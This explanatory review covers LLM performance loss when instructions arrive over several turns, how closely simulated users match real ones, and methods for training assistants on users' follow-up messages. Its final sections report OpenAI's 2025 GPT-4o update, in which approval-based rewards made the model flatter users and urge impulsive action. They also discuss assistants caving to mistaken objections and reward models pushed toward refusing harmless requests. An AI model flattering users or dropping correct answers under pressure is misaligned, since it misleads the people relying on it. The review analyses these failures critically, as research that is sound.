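Laban and colleagues attribute the loss to four behaviors. The models answered too early and filled the gaps with assumptions, built on their own wrong answers, neglected what the user said in the middle of the conversation, and wrote too much. Long replies contain more assumptions, which a model may later confuse with the user's requirements. For example, if an assistant chose small print for the hydrologist's chart, it might then treat small print as her choice.

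An experiment with reminders supports this explanation. After a split conversation failed, the simulated user told the assistant that its answers were wrong and restated every piece in a final message. GPT-4o then scored 77% on the four tasks with right or wrong answers, compared with 59% without the reminder and 91% when it received the list at the start. The final message contained everything the assistant needed, so the earlier failed attempts probably still lowered its score.

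*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) also compared responses with and without a flawed history, and found signs that models anchor on it. It used conversations chosen because a model had often failed in them, so it can't show how common the problem is.

Repeating all the earlier pieces of the instructions in every message closed 31% of the gap in scores between the split and original instructions for GPT-4o-mini, and 18% for GPT-4o. A chat program could do this automatically. Warning the assistant that the user would probably leave things out and add them over several turns raised scores by only about 1%.

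Laban and colleagues also split 31 instructions into two to eight pieces and conclude that the number of pieces hardly matters once there are at least two. Their results for GPT-4o suggest that it does matter. The gap between the model's good and bad runs was 19 points with the whole instruction, 49 with two pieces and 71 with eight. For GPT-4o-mini, the gap rose from 32 points with the whole instruction to 65 with three pieces, then stayed between 53 and 59 with more pieces.

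### Less able or less reliable

That gap between good and bad runs is one of two measures that the study uses to separate ability from reliability. For each instruction and model,

aptitude = 90th percentile of the ten scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile.

Splitting the instructions lowered aptitude by 16% on average but more than doubled unreliability, from about 24 points to 50. Laban and colleagues conclude that the models mainly became less reliable rather than less able.

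The measures of aptitude and unreliability make that conclusion almost inevitable. In four of the six tasks, an answer scores either 0 or 100. If a model solves a problem in all ten runs when it gets the whole instruction at once, but in only two of ten when it gets the instruction in pieces, its aptitude stays at 100 while its unreliability rises from 0 to 100. A model can therefore show only a small loss of aptitude even if it usually fails.

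The measures show that models solve most of the split problems some of the time, so trying again may help when a conversation has gone wrong. The paper advises users to start a new chat, preferably with all their requirements in the first message. They can ask the assistant to compile the list.

Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, didn't solve the problem. At a temperature of zero, GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 17.8 to 2.8 points when it got the whole instruction at once. In split conversations, its unreliability was still about 30 points, even when the researchers also set the simulated user's temperature to zero. A model's output can still vary a little at that setting, and a small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

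### Whether newer models do better

Laban's team has since repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports an average loss of 33%, down from 39%, with some models losing only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the article describes a comparison with the list of pieces rather than the original instruction, and the older models lost about 36% by that measure.

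Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, applied the method to a different task. They split 750 questions that require linking several facts, tested ten old and new models, and scored each answer by how much its words overlapped with the correct answer. Splitting the questions lowered scores by 17% when the models answered from memory and by 11.7% when they could search a collection of documents.

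Most of this loss came from the rewording. With search, scores fell by an average of 5.1 points out of 100. Averaged over the seven search methods, turning the question into a list of pieces lowered scores by 5.8 points, and spreading the pieces over several messages raised them by 0.6. The assistant also searched several times when there were several messages, which gave it more chances to find the right document and may have hidden some harm from the conversation itself. Without search, rewording accounted for 2.5 of the 4.0 points lost and the conversation for 1.5.

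In the same study, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest scores but lost 5.4 points with search, while Google's much smaller Gemma 4 31B lost only 0.7. So a model that does well on complete questions may still do badly on split ones.

Results with voice assistants depend on the choice of control. In *SCB* (2026), all four commercial systems scored 5 to 25 percentage points lower when they received an instruction one piece per message than when they received all the pieces at once. But one of them, GPT-4o Realtime, did better with the split instruction (76.6% correct) than with the original instruction (70.0%).

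Ordinary follow-up requests seem to cause less trouble than split instructions. *ToolTurns* (2026) gave assistants a task that required other software, then two follow-up tasks that depended on the conversation so far. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on the opening request and 68.6% on the second follow-up. Even this drop may not come from the conversation, because the judge had no access to the evidence the assistant had gathered for earlier tasks, so it might have marked down correct answers that reused that evidence.

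So the effect has shrunk only slightly on the original tasks, though some models hardly show it on other tasks. The newest models named in these tests, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Luna, already have stronger successors.

Training can also reduce this weakness. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained small models to wait while information was missing, then answer as they would have answered the complete request. The accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on split instructions rose from 44.7% to 71.7%. Since the training used the model's own answers to complete requests as its guide, the gain suggests that much of the original loss came from a habit of answering too soon.

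*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) also argues that the models don't lack ability. It puts a second model between the user and the assistant that rewrites the user's messages as explicit instructions, and reports much smaller losses across several models.

### Users who keep quiet and users who are wrong

A split instruction tests whether an assistant can combine stated requirements, but not whether it can discover an unstated goal, because the simulated user eventually reveals every piece even if the assistant never asks. For example, the user would mention the hydrologist's lecture hall in the fourth message regardless.

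To test whether the assistant discovers that the chart is for a lecture hall, the tester has to make the simulator withhold that fact until the assistant asks about it or produces a chart that wouldn't work there. The tester must then decide what counts as asking. "Where will you show this?" clearly does, but "Is there anything else I should know?" is harder to judge. A real hydrologist might answer "no" because she doesn't realize that the room matters, while a cooperative simulator would probably mention the talk.

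Scoring also has to account for the user's effort. An assistant could uncover every preference by asking 40 questions, but that is more than a real user would put up with. A tester could subtract a penalty for each question, as in the calculation about the hydrologist's label size, or report the quality of the result and the number of questions separately.

When the simulated users in the split conversations send the reminder message saying that the assistant's earlier answers were incorrect, they are also always right, because a correct answer would have ended the conversation. The test therefore doesn't penalize an assistant that gives in to every complaint. In real use, such an assistant would sometimes replace a correct answer with a wrong one, misreading a user who wants the truth more than agreement.

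Mistaken objections become a larger share of all objections as assistants improve. Suppose users object to 60% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. If the assistant is right 70% of the time, 16% of the objections it receives are mistaken, and this rises to 61% if it is right 95% of the time. A test therefore needs both justified and mistaken objections, scored separately. An assistant that always backs down would get full marks on the justified ones and zero on the mistaken ones.

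### Comparing simulated users with real ones

Both kinds of test assume that a language model can stand in for a person. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) checked this for 24 user simulators in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*. They used 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat, and GPT-4o's summary of each user's goal. Each simulator received a user's goal and pursued it in a new conversation with Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B as the assistant.

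The team compared how the users behaved, rather than the words they used. A language model described the user's behavior in every conversation, real or simulated, under six headings:

- how the user makes requests
- how the user responds to the assistant
- how and when the user gives background information
- the user's tone, length and politeness
- what each message does in the conversation, according to one standard set of labels
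- the same, according to a second set

Another program turned each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions got similar numbers, and sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters. If a simulator behaves like real users, its conversations should fall into the same clusters as theirs, in the same proportions.

To check that the clusters were meaningful, the researchers showed 15 people sets of three descriptions, two from one cluster and one from another. The participants picked the odd one out 87% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

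The measure of the difference is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. If *P* gives the share of real conversations in each cluster, *Q* gives the simulated shares and *M* is the average of the two, then

JS = ½ Σ *P* ln(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* ln(*Q*/*M*),

where each sum runs over all the clusters.

Suppose there are only two clusters, terse users and chatty users. The real users are 80% terse and 20% chatty, and the simulated users are 20% terse and 80% chatty. Each cluster's average share is therefore 50%. The first sum is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 ≈ 0.19. The second sum is the same with the clusters swapped, so the divergence is also 0.19. It would be 0 if the shares were identical and 0.69 if the two groups had no cluster in common.

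The last column applies the same example to the published results. For each gap, it shows the split between terse and chatty real users that would produce that gap if the simulated users had the reverse split.

| Comparison | Gap | Equivalent split |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real users and other real users | 0.02–0.03 | about 60/40 |
| Real users and the best simulator, coding | 0.25 | 84/16 |
| Real users and the best simulator, writing | 0.41 | 92/8 |

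To compare real users with each other, Mehri and colleagues matched each conversation with one in which a different person had a similar goal. Chance alone would produce a gap of about 0.025 between two samples of 5,000 conversations spread over 500 clusters, so the two groups of real users are about as similar as this method can show.

Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to real users on coding, only slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 and a small model trained to simulate people. UserLM-8b's score of 0.41 on writing is probably too favourable, because its makers trained it on WildChat conversations that overlap with the test. The next best simulator scored 0.47.

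Part of the gap may come from the difference in assistants. The real users talked to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, while the simulated ones talked to Qwen3.5-122B, a much newer model. People write differently when the replies are better, so even a perfect simulator would show some gap. The team could measure this effect by having real people pursue the same goals with the newer model.

### Too polite and too much alike

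To find out what the simulators got wrong, Mehri and colleagues looked for clusters dominated by either real or simulated users. They report this analysis only for Gemini 3.1 Pro on coding. The model imitated some common behaviors well, such as asking for alternatives, rejecting a solution and pointing out errors. But it rarely produced terse, businesslike messages or flat orders, and it added greetings, farewells, thanks and enthusiasm that were rare among the real users.

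Simulated users tend to be more polite than the real users in logs. A simulated hydrologist, for example, would be more likely to write "This is awesome, thank you! Could you also enlarge the labels?" than "Still too busy." By contrast, Claude rated more than four-fifths of its users as blunt in the study by Shao and colleagues, and open praise is scarce in public logs.

One possible cause is that developers train language models to be pleasant assistants, and the models remain pleasant when they simulate users. In a preliminary experiment on writing tasks, a small Qwen model simulated users better before this training than after it.

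Simulators also tend to resemble each other. In 30% of the comparisons between two simulators, the gap was below 0.10, far smaller than the gap between any simulator and real users. Testing an assistant with several simulators therefore adds less variety than one might expect. Mixing conversations from Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 reduced the gap with real users on coding only from 0.25 to 0.23.

### Describing one user more closely

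A simulator given only the user's goal has to make up the user's other traits. In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, a follow-up paper from October, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) tried to give the simulator more information about the user. A model reads a real conversation and writes two descriptions, one of the user's task and one of the user's habits. A simulator uses them to play the user in a new conversation, and a judge compares the two conversations and explains what the descriptions missed. The first model then improves its descriptions.

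The simulated users scored 3.4 out of 10 for similarity to the originals when an untrained small model wrote the descriptions. Ten rounds of feedback raised this to 6.1. The team also trained the small model on improved descriptions so that it could write better ones without feedback. With the trained model's descriptions, the simulated users scored 4.95, compared with 3.9 for descriptions by the far larger GPT-5.5. GPT-5.4 mini judged the similarity, and when it preferred one of two simulated conversations, the researchers' labels agreed 88% of the time. Two of the seven collections of conversations were themselves simulated, so the test partly measured how well one simulator can imitate another.

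The better descriptions replaced vague phrases such as "goal-oriented" with instructions that a simulator could follow, including things it shouldn't do. For example, they specified that a user adds constraints gradually instead of giving them all at the start. They also captured late requirements and changes of direction more consistently. Without such instructions, a simulator may state everything at once, which would leave no unstated goals to test.

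The sequel reports that these descriptions also brought the simulated population closer to the real one, with gaps of 0.27 to 0.39 depending on the method. These figures aren't comparable with the earlier paper's, because the sequel's 500 clusters held only 700 real conversations and their simulated counterparts. With so few conversations per cluster, chance alone could produce a gap of roughly 0.2.

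Knowing how someone behaved in one conversation helps only a little in simulating another. The team took 147 ThoughtTrace participants with at least two conversations each and simulated one conversation using a description of the person's habits from another. For every trained version of the model that wrote the descriptions, this worked modestly better than using a stranger's habits. The simulation was much closer to the real conversation when the description came from that same conversation.

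People may well behave differently when they plan a trip and when they fix a spreadsheet, and one short conversation may not reveal much about a person. GPT-5.4 mini had similar trouble recognizing people. When asked which of four conversations was by the same person as a given one, it chose correctly 44% of the time from the full text and 51% from the best descriptions of habits, a difference of ten people. Guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

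A developer therefore can't record a user's habits once and expect a simulator to reproduce them in every task. The hydrologist might fully specify a statistical analysis but forget to say where she will show the chart.

### How far to trust the scores

The differences between simulated and real users matter less in tests that split instructions across messages. These tests compare the same model on the same problem with and without the split, and extra thanks from the simulated user are unlikely to explain a drop in score from 88 to 36. Simulators were also closer to real users in how they made requests and gave background than in tone. The tests are good evidence that the models have trouble combining requirements that arrive separately.

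These tests are poor evidence of how often this happens to real users. Laban and colleagues call their experiment a controlled stress test, and they believe that real losses are probably larger, because people misunderstand terms, give up or want something impossible. But real losses could also be smaller, because few people would split a short maths problem across five messages. The simulated user also mostly supplies the next piece of the problem after a wrong answer, whereas a real user may ask for a correction, as the hydrologist does by writing "put the stations back" after looking at the chart.

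Tests of hidden preferences depend much more on the simulator, because the assistant can learn only what the simulator reveals. A simulator that answers every question fully will make an assistant that asks a lot look better than it would with people like the man in Google's health study, who tended to answer one question out of three. If the simulator thanks the assistant for a mediocre chart, the assistant gets no hint that anything is missing.

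Differences between simulated and real users can distort a score substantially. Suppose an assistant discovers the hidden preference of 80% of chatty users and 50% of terse ones. The best gap on coding corresponds to a split in which 84% of simulated users are chatty, compared with 16% of real ones. The assistant would score 75% in the test and 55% in real use.

A tester could correct for this by reporting results separately for each type of user and weighting them by how common each type is among real people. That works only if the simulator produces enough terse users to measure. Comparing two assistants is safer than relying on either score alone, provided the user's manner affects both scores equally. It probably doesn't when one assistant relies on asking questions and the other on guessing from the first message, since only the one that asks depends on users who answer.

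## Training assistants on users' follow-up messages

A company with a popular assistant already has millions of real reactions to its replies in its logs, so it doesn't need simulated users to see how people react. Developers usually train assistants on comparisons made by paid people or other models. Follow-up messages would be cheaper, and they come from people who needed the answer. But before training on a message, a developer has to decide what it means, which requires a theory of why people write what they do.

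### A message as a choice

The clearest version of that theory comes from robotics. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat anything a person does in response to a machine as a choice among options, in which better options are more likely but not certain. "Better" means a higher *reward*, a number for how well the outcome serves the person's goal. The probability that the person chooses option *c* is

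P(*c*) = exp(*β r*(*c*)) / Σ exp(*β r*(*c*′)),

where *r*(*c*) is the reward of the outcome that *c* leads to, and the sum runs over all the options. The number *β* describes how reliably people choose. At zero they pick at random, and the larger it is, the more often they pick the best option. A machine that observes the choice can then use Bayes' rule to work backward, giving more weight to goals under which that choice was likely.

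The log records only what the person chose, so the developer has to specify what else the person could have done and what would have happened. Someone who switches off a robot could have done nothing, which suggests that they preferred a robot standing still to whatever it was about to do. Similarly, when the hydrologist writes "Still too busy", the alternative was to keep the chart and move on.

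With only those two options, the chance of a complaint is 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*Δ)), where Δ is how much better a corrected chart would be, so more than half of disappointed users would be expected to complain. But in ThoughtTrace, users seemed to express only 45% of their dissatisfaction in their next messages. The formula fits that figure if *β*Δ = ln(0.45/0.55) ≈ −0.2, which would mean that users slightly preferred the replies that disappointed them.

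The obvious explanation is that complaining takes effort. If the developer subtracts that effort, *k*, from the benefit, Δ, a tired user's silence about a bad chart no longer has to mean approval. But *k* differs between users, and the log doesn't record it.

Politeness and habit distort follow-up messages differently from random slips. Someone who writes "Perfect, thanks" about a mediocre chart may only be polite, and someone who thanks every assistant after every reply reveals nothing about this one. *β* allows for random slips, which roughly cancel out over many users, but courtesy biases messages in one direction, so a larger log only makes the developer more confident in the wrong answer. Jeon and colleagues warn that a machine with a wrong model of people may infer a worse goal than a designer would have written by hand.

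Praise also depends on what people expected. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded or punished a robot according to whether it beat their expectations. Jeon and colleagues therefore interpret a punishment as "worse than I expected" rather than "bad". A user who expected little of a chatbot in 2023 may have thanked it for a reply that would annoy them today. Most of the training experiments below use logs from 2023 and 2024.

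### Copying praised replies and rewriting bad ones

The two methods from 2024 are now mostly of historical interest, but later teams built on both. Don-Yehiya and colleagues began with the simplest idea, training a model to imitate replies that users praised. They trained three small models, which had learned to continue text but not to chat, on 8,448 such replies from LMSYS-Chat-1M. For each model, a person compared 100 pairs of answers and preferred the trained version in 69 to 81.5% of them.

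The team also trained the largest model on the same number of random chats, and it did nearly as well. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning the general form of a chat. Adding replies that users had criticized raised the score by another one to four points, depending on the judge. This step used KTO, a training method that needs only a "good" or "bad" mark on each reply.

Shi and colleagues also used the content of complaints. For each complaint in WildChat, GPT-4 summarized what the user wanted, such as a shorter answer, and wrote a new reply that followed the summary. The researchers paired each new reply, marked as preferred, with the original, marked as rejected, which gave 20,281 pairs. They first trained three small models to imitate the preferred replies, then trained them on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), the method used in the ThoughtTrace experiment.

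For comparison, the team trained the same models on pairs that GPT-4 had written and judged without user feedback, using requests from the UltraFeedback collection. The paper reports that models trained on users' complaints consistently did better. This overstates the results. When the training on complaints used GPT-4's replies, Qwen 2 did slightly worse than in the comparison on two of the four scores, and the other two models each did worse on one.

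A more relevant test used 540 requests from WildChat users whose conversations were not in the training data. With GPT-4 as the judge, Llama 3 trained on complaints beat the version trained on UltraFeedback 45.5% of the time and lost 38.8%. Its win rate rose to 50.8% when GPT-4 was also given a summary of what the user had wanted. But the team had picked requests from users with typical preferences, so the test provides little evidence about unusual ones.

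### Letting the model supply the better reply

Later methods don't need a stronger model to write the improved replies. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the reply that drew a complaint as the rejected reply in each pair. The model being trained reads the conversation, including the complaint, and writes the preferred one. It then trains on the pairs with DPO, writes new replies and repeats. Training started with 491 cases in which a dissatisfied user had become satisfied, then used about 11,000 complaints from Shi and colleagues' data.

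After two rounds, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score rose from 48.7 to 51.7 on WildBench, a test made of difficult requests from real users. On AlpacaEval, where a judge compares a model's answers to 805 questions with reference answers, its win rate rose by nine points, but by only three after adjusting for answer length, so longer answers probably account for much of the gain.

The study's comparisons suggest that users' reactions may not explain the improvement. The rejected replies all came from older versions of ChatGPT, so the model may only have learned not to write like them. In a rival method called SPIN, the preferred replies were old ChatGPT answers that had satisfied users, and the WildBench score fell to 37.9. In another, IterDPO, the new model wrote both replies and was given the user's complaint only when writing the preferred one. With the full data, its score fell to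 46.2. Scores therefore improved when the model was trained away from old replies, but not when it was trained toward them or when only the complaints were used. The team could test this explanation by rejecting random ChatGPT replies instead of ones that disappointed users.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods of training a small Llama model. In the first, the model rewrites a reply after reading a follow-up such as "Could you provide more details?", and DPO trains it to prefer the rewrite. GPT-4o classified 26.5% of all user messages in WildChat as follow-ups of this kind. The second method needs no follow-up: the model writes 64 replies to a request, and a *reward model*, a program that scores replies, picks the best and the worst. Both methods also use a short profile of the user, which a model compiles from that person's earlier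 conversations.

Ten people each compared 50 pairs of replies, and they preferred the trained models to the original Llama about 73% of the time. But the first method depended heavily on a reward model to filter out poor examples. On a test that imitates users' own judgements, the method gained about 23 points with the filter and 2.5 without it. The reward model was trained on conventional comparisons, so much of the improvement may reflect what it learned from them rather than the preferences of the users in the log.

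Another weakness of the data is that users' complaints were about replies the training data no longer contained. To avoid training on ChatGPT's writing, Jin and colleagues kept only the users' messages and had Llama write new replies to go between them. If Llama's version of the hydrologist's chart still had all five stations, "put the stations back" would make no sense. The filter may have removed some of these mismatches.

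### Learning from hindsight

A third approach avoids rewriting altogether. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, show the model a reply from the log and have it calculate the probability of each word twice, once from the conversation so far and once with the user's next message added. The training signal for a word is

*A* = ln [P(word | conversation, follow-up) / P(word | conversation)].

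Suppose a user asks for an email to a colleague, gets one that begins "Hey", and then asks for a formal tone. If the model gives "Hey" a probability of 20% without the follow-up and 2% with it, *A* is ln(0.1), or −2.3, and training makes "Hey" less likely in reply to the first request. Words that the follow-up makes more likely get a positive signal. If the user instead asks for 27 × 4, the probabilities barely change and the model learns almost nothing, which is sensible because the question isn't feedback on the email.

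The team trained four small models on 14,000 of the conversations that Shi and colleagues had selected for feedback.

| Model | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Hard questions, mostly maths and coding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| Olmo3-7B, earlier version | 34.3 → 35.2 | 2.4 → 2.4 |
| Olmo3-7B, later version | 50.4 → 51.8 | 1.7 → 2.0 |

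Apart from the first, the AlpacaEval gains are small. With 805 questions, the sampling error of a single score can be nearly two points. When Kleine Buening and colleagues used 14,000 random WildChat conversations instead, Qwen3-8B gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval and lost 0.6 on the hard questions. Like the Wang team, they were training on replies from older ChatGPT models, but their method didn't work by copying, since simply imitating those replies halved Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score.

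The same procedure can adapt a model to one person. With a simulated user who liked concise, casual answers, the adapted model beat the original in more than 85% of comparisons after 50 exchanges. When the user's preferences reversed after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted to the new ones. However, another Qwen model both simulated the user and judged the results, and a real person would probably express preferences less consistently.

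Hindsight causes a problem when a user adds a requirement late. Once the hydrologist asks for bigger labels, the model has the information to identify them as the better choice, and training pushes it to draw them next time from the first request alone. If her file was called "conference_slides_data", the model may learn to use such clues. If most people who ask for a chart want bigger labels, it learns a better default. If neither is true, it learns to guess what users want. The rewriting methods share this problem. They give the model little reason to ask where she will show the chart, because whoever writes the improved reply already knows what she said next.

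### Scoring replies and learning from edits

In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on follow-up messages and then used it to train an assistant. A reward model can score replies even to requests that have no follow-up. The team used an open OpenAI model to sort WildChat's follow-ups into five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, then discarded the neutral level and kept about 186,000 examples. The reward model learned to predict the level from the conversation and the reply.

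In a sample of 10,000 follow-ups, 82% were neutral and only 1% positive. To get more positive examples, Peng and colleagues counted related follow-up questions as a mild sign of satisfaction. They also relabelled about 12,000 neutral messages that closely resembled a positive one nearby in the same conversation. ThoughtTrace gives reason to doubt that follow-up questions show satisfaction, since its participants extended the task about as often after replies they disliked as after ones they liked. Shi and colleagues would count the hydrologist's request for bigger labels as dissatisfaction, so a model trained on their labels could learn that the chart was bad, while one trained on Peng's could learn from the same message that it was good.

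Still, the reward model did well on tests of picking the correct answer over a more polished wrong one. Its larger version scored 69.7% on the hardest such test, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models. It did slightly worse than the best conventional model at predicting which of two answers people prefer (62.5% against 64.6%). For the same amount of data, drawing examples from ten times as many users produced a better reward model, which suggests that a log covering many users is more useful than an equally large one from a few.

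Edits are a more direct source than comments such as "Still too busy" because they show exactly what the user wanted in place of the assistant's words. Wang and colleagues describe a method by Gao and colleagues (2024) that infers a writer's preferences from the changes they make to an assistant's drafts. It trains a separate component to steer later drafts without changing the language model, so one writer's preference for short sentences needn't affect anyone else. But, as with deleted code, an edit doesn't always mean that the assistant was wrong, and an assistant can't learn from edits that people make after copying the text into another program.

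### How much the users contribute

Nearly every method improves on the untrained model but, as in the ThoughtTrace experiment, much of the gain may come from training on good replies of any kind. Some studies include a comparison that comes closer to isolating the users' contribution. The table gives length-adjusted AlpacaEval scores.

| Study and test | Before training | Trained without users' feedback | Trained with it |
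| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues, wins against the untrained model | – | 75% | 78% |
| Shi and colleagues, Phi 3 on AlpacaEval | 24.3 | 32.5 | 34.9 |
| Shi and colleagues, Qwen 2 on AlpacaEval | 28.7 | 40.6 | 39.4 |
| Jin and colleagues, rewrites, AlpacaEval | 20.9 | 34.7 | 35.2 |
| Jin and colleagues, rewrites, judge who knows the user's history | 32.5 | 46.3 | 52.0 |
| Peng and colleagues, AlpacaEval | 33.1 | 37.9 | 41.3 |

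On general tests, the feedback changes scores by between −1.2 and 3.4 points, usually much less than the rest of the training does. It adds 5.7 points in the one test where the judge, OpenAI's o3, had first read the user's earlier conversations. This difference makes sense because AlpacaEval's questions aren't tied to a particular user whose unstated goals a model could get right or wrong. Peng and colleagues' comparison isolates the effect of the feedback less well, because their alternative was a reward model with a different design, which may have contributed to its lower score.

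The strongest negative evidence comes from Liu and colleagues. They had GPT-4o-mini write new replies to old requests and trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate them. GPT-4o-mini saw either the request alone or the request, the old reply and the user's complaint. The team tested the results on MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-part questions written by people, and on 500 of the longer requests in WildBench. These are the scores after training on WildChat:

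| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO on praised and criticized replies | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New replies to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New replies to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written after reading the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

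Reading the complaint helped on the short questions but hurt on the long ones, where Vicuna did worse than before any training. With requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M, reading the complaint again hurt both models on WildBench. On MT-Bench, it helped Vicuna and made no difference to Mistral.

Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are clear and detailed, so a model trained to look for unstated goals may follow the stated instructions less closely. That would be a real drawback of such training. A simpler possible explanation is that the complaint-guided replies carried over mistakes from the old ones. GPT-4o-mini was given the flawed old reply only when it was also given the complaint, and models tend to build on wrong answers already in the conversation. In a direct comparison on LMSYS requests, a reward model preferred the complaint-guided reply only 48% of the time, even when it was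 given the complaint. Giving GPT-4o-mini the complaint without the old reply would separate the two explanations.

The labels also contain many errors because the team used its unreliable detector to find the complaints. But Wang and colleagues' results show that training on logged complaints doesn't always lower WildBench scores, so the method matters as well as the data.

### When the user is wrong to complain

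Some users complain because an assistant rightly refused to help, while others praise it for giving help it should have refused. Many of the users who praised replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M did so for this second reason, so a developer who favors praised replies in training will also favor some that the assistant should not have given.

Peng and colleagues measured how much unjustified complaints can harm a reward model. They used a model to find negative feedback on proper refusals and corrected 572 labels, about 0.3% of the data. The correction raised the share of test cases in which the smaller version of their reward model preferred a refusal to a harmful answer from 28.5% to 90.4%. So few labels probably had such a large effect because little else in the data concerned refusals.

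The correction made the reward model less accurate on harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, a drawback the paper hardly discusses. The model should prefer the helpful answer to these requests, but its accuracy fell from 97.0% to 72.0%. An assistant trained with the corrected version might refuse more harmless requests, and users would be right to complain about that.

As a simpler precaution, Shi and colleagues told GPT-4 that its improved replies should be safe, though they acknowledge that this isn't foolproof. Kleine Buening and colleagues note that their method can't by itself distinguish an honest correction from an attempt to manipulate the model. This limitation matters most if an assistant keeps learning from the same person.

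### Approval as a target

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

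During training, OpenAI scores the model's replies with several reward signals. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose, for example, that the main signal favors a candid reply over a flattering one by 0.6 points, and each of three changes favors the flattering reply by 0.25. The candid reply stays ahead after one or two of these changes, but all three add up to 0.75, and training starts to reward flattery.

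OpenAI's checks missed the problem. Its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users in a trial of the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and went ahead because users had responded well. The trial was a poor safeguard because training had rewarded the model partly for users' approval, and a model that had learned to win approval would be expected to pass.

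The episode concerned ratings, not follow-up messages, so it isn't direct evidence against the methods above. A thumbs-up doesn't show why the user liked a reply, and Wang and colleagues put the share of users who give explicit feedback at only 1 to 3%. In a repair, the user states what to change, as when the hydrologist asks for her two stations back, and flattery won't satisfy that request.

Other follow-ups are closer to ratings. "Perfect, thanks" is like a thumbs-up, and an objection to a correct answer is like a thumbs-down. An assistant that learns to avoid complaints could learn to give in to such objections. Training on the content of repairs should therefore carry less risk of sycophancy than training on whether users sound pleased, though none of these studies compares the two risks.

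OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release even when trials with users look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its expert testers and in some cases let volunteers try a model early. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily instead.

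Collecting ratings later would catch some failures that immediate ratings and follow-up messages miss. If the hydrologist rated her chart after the conference, she would know that the back rows couldn't read it. Later ratings would help less with flattery, because someone who never finds out that the advice was bad can stay pleased with it for months.
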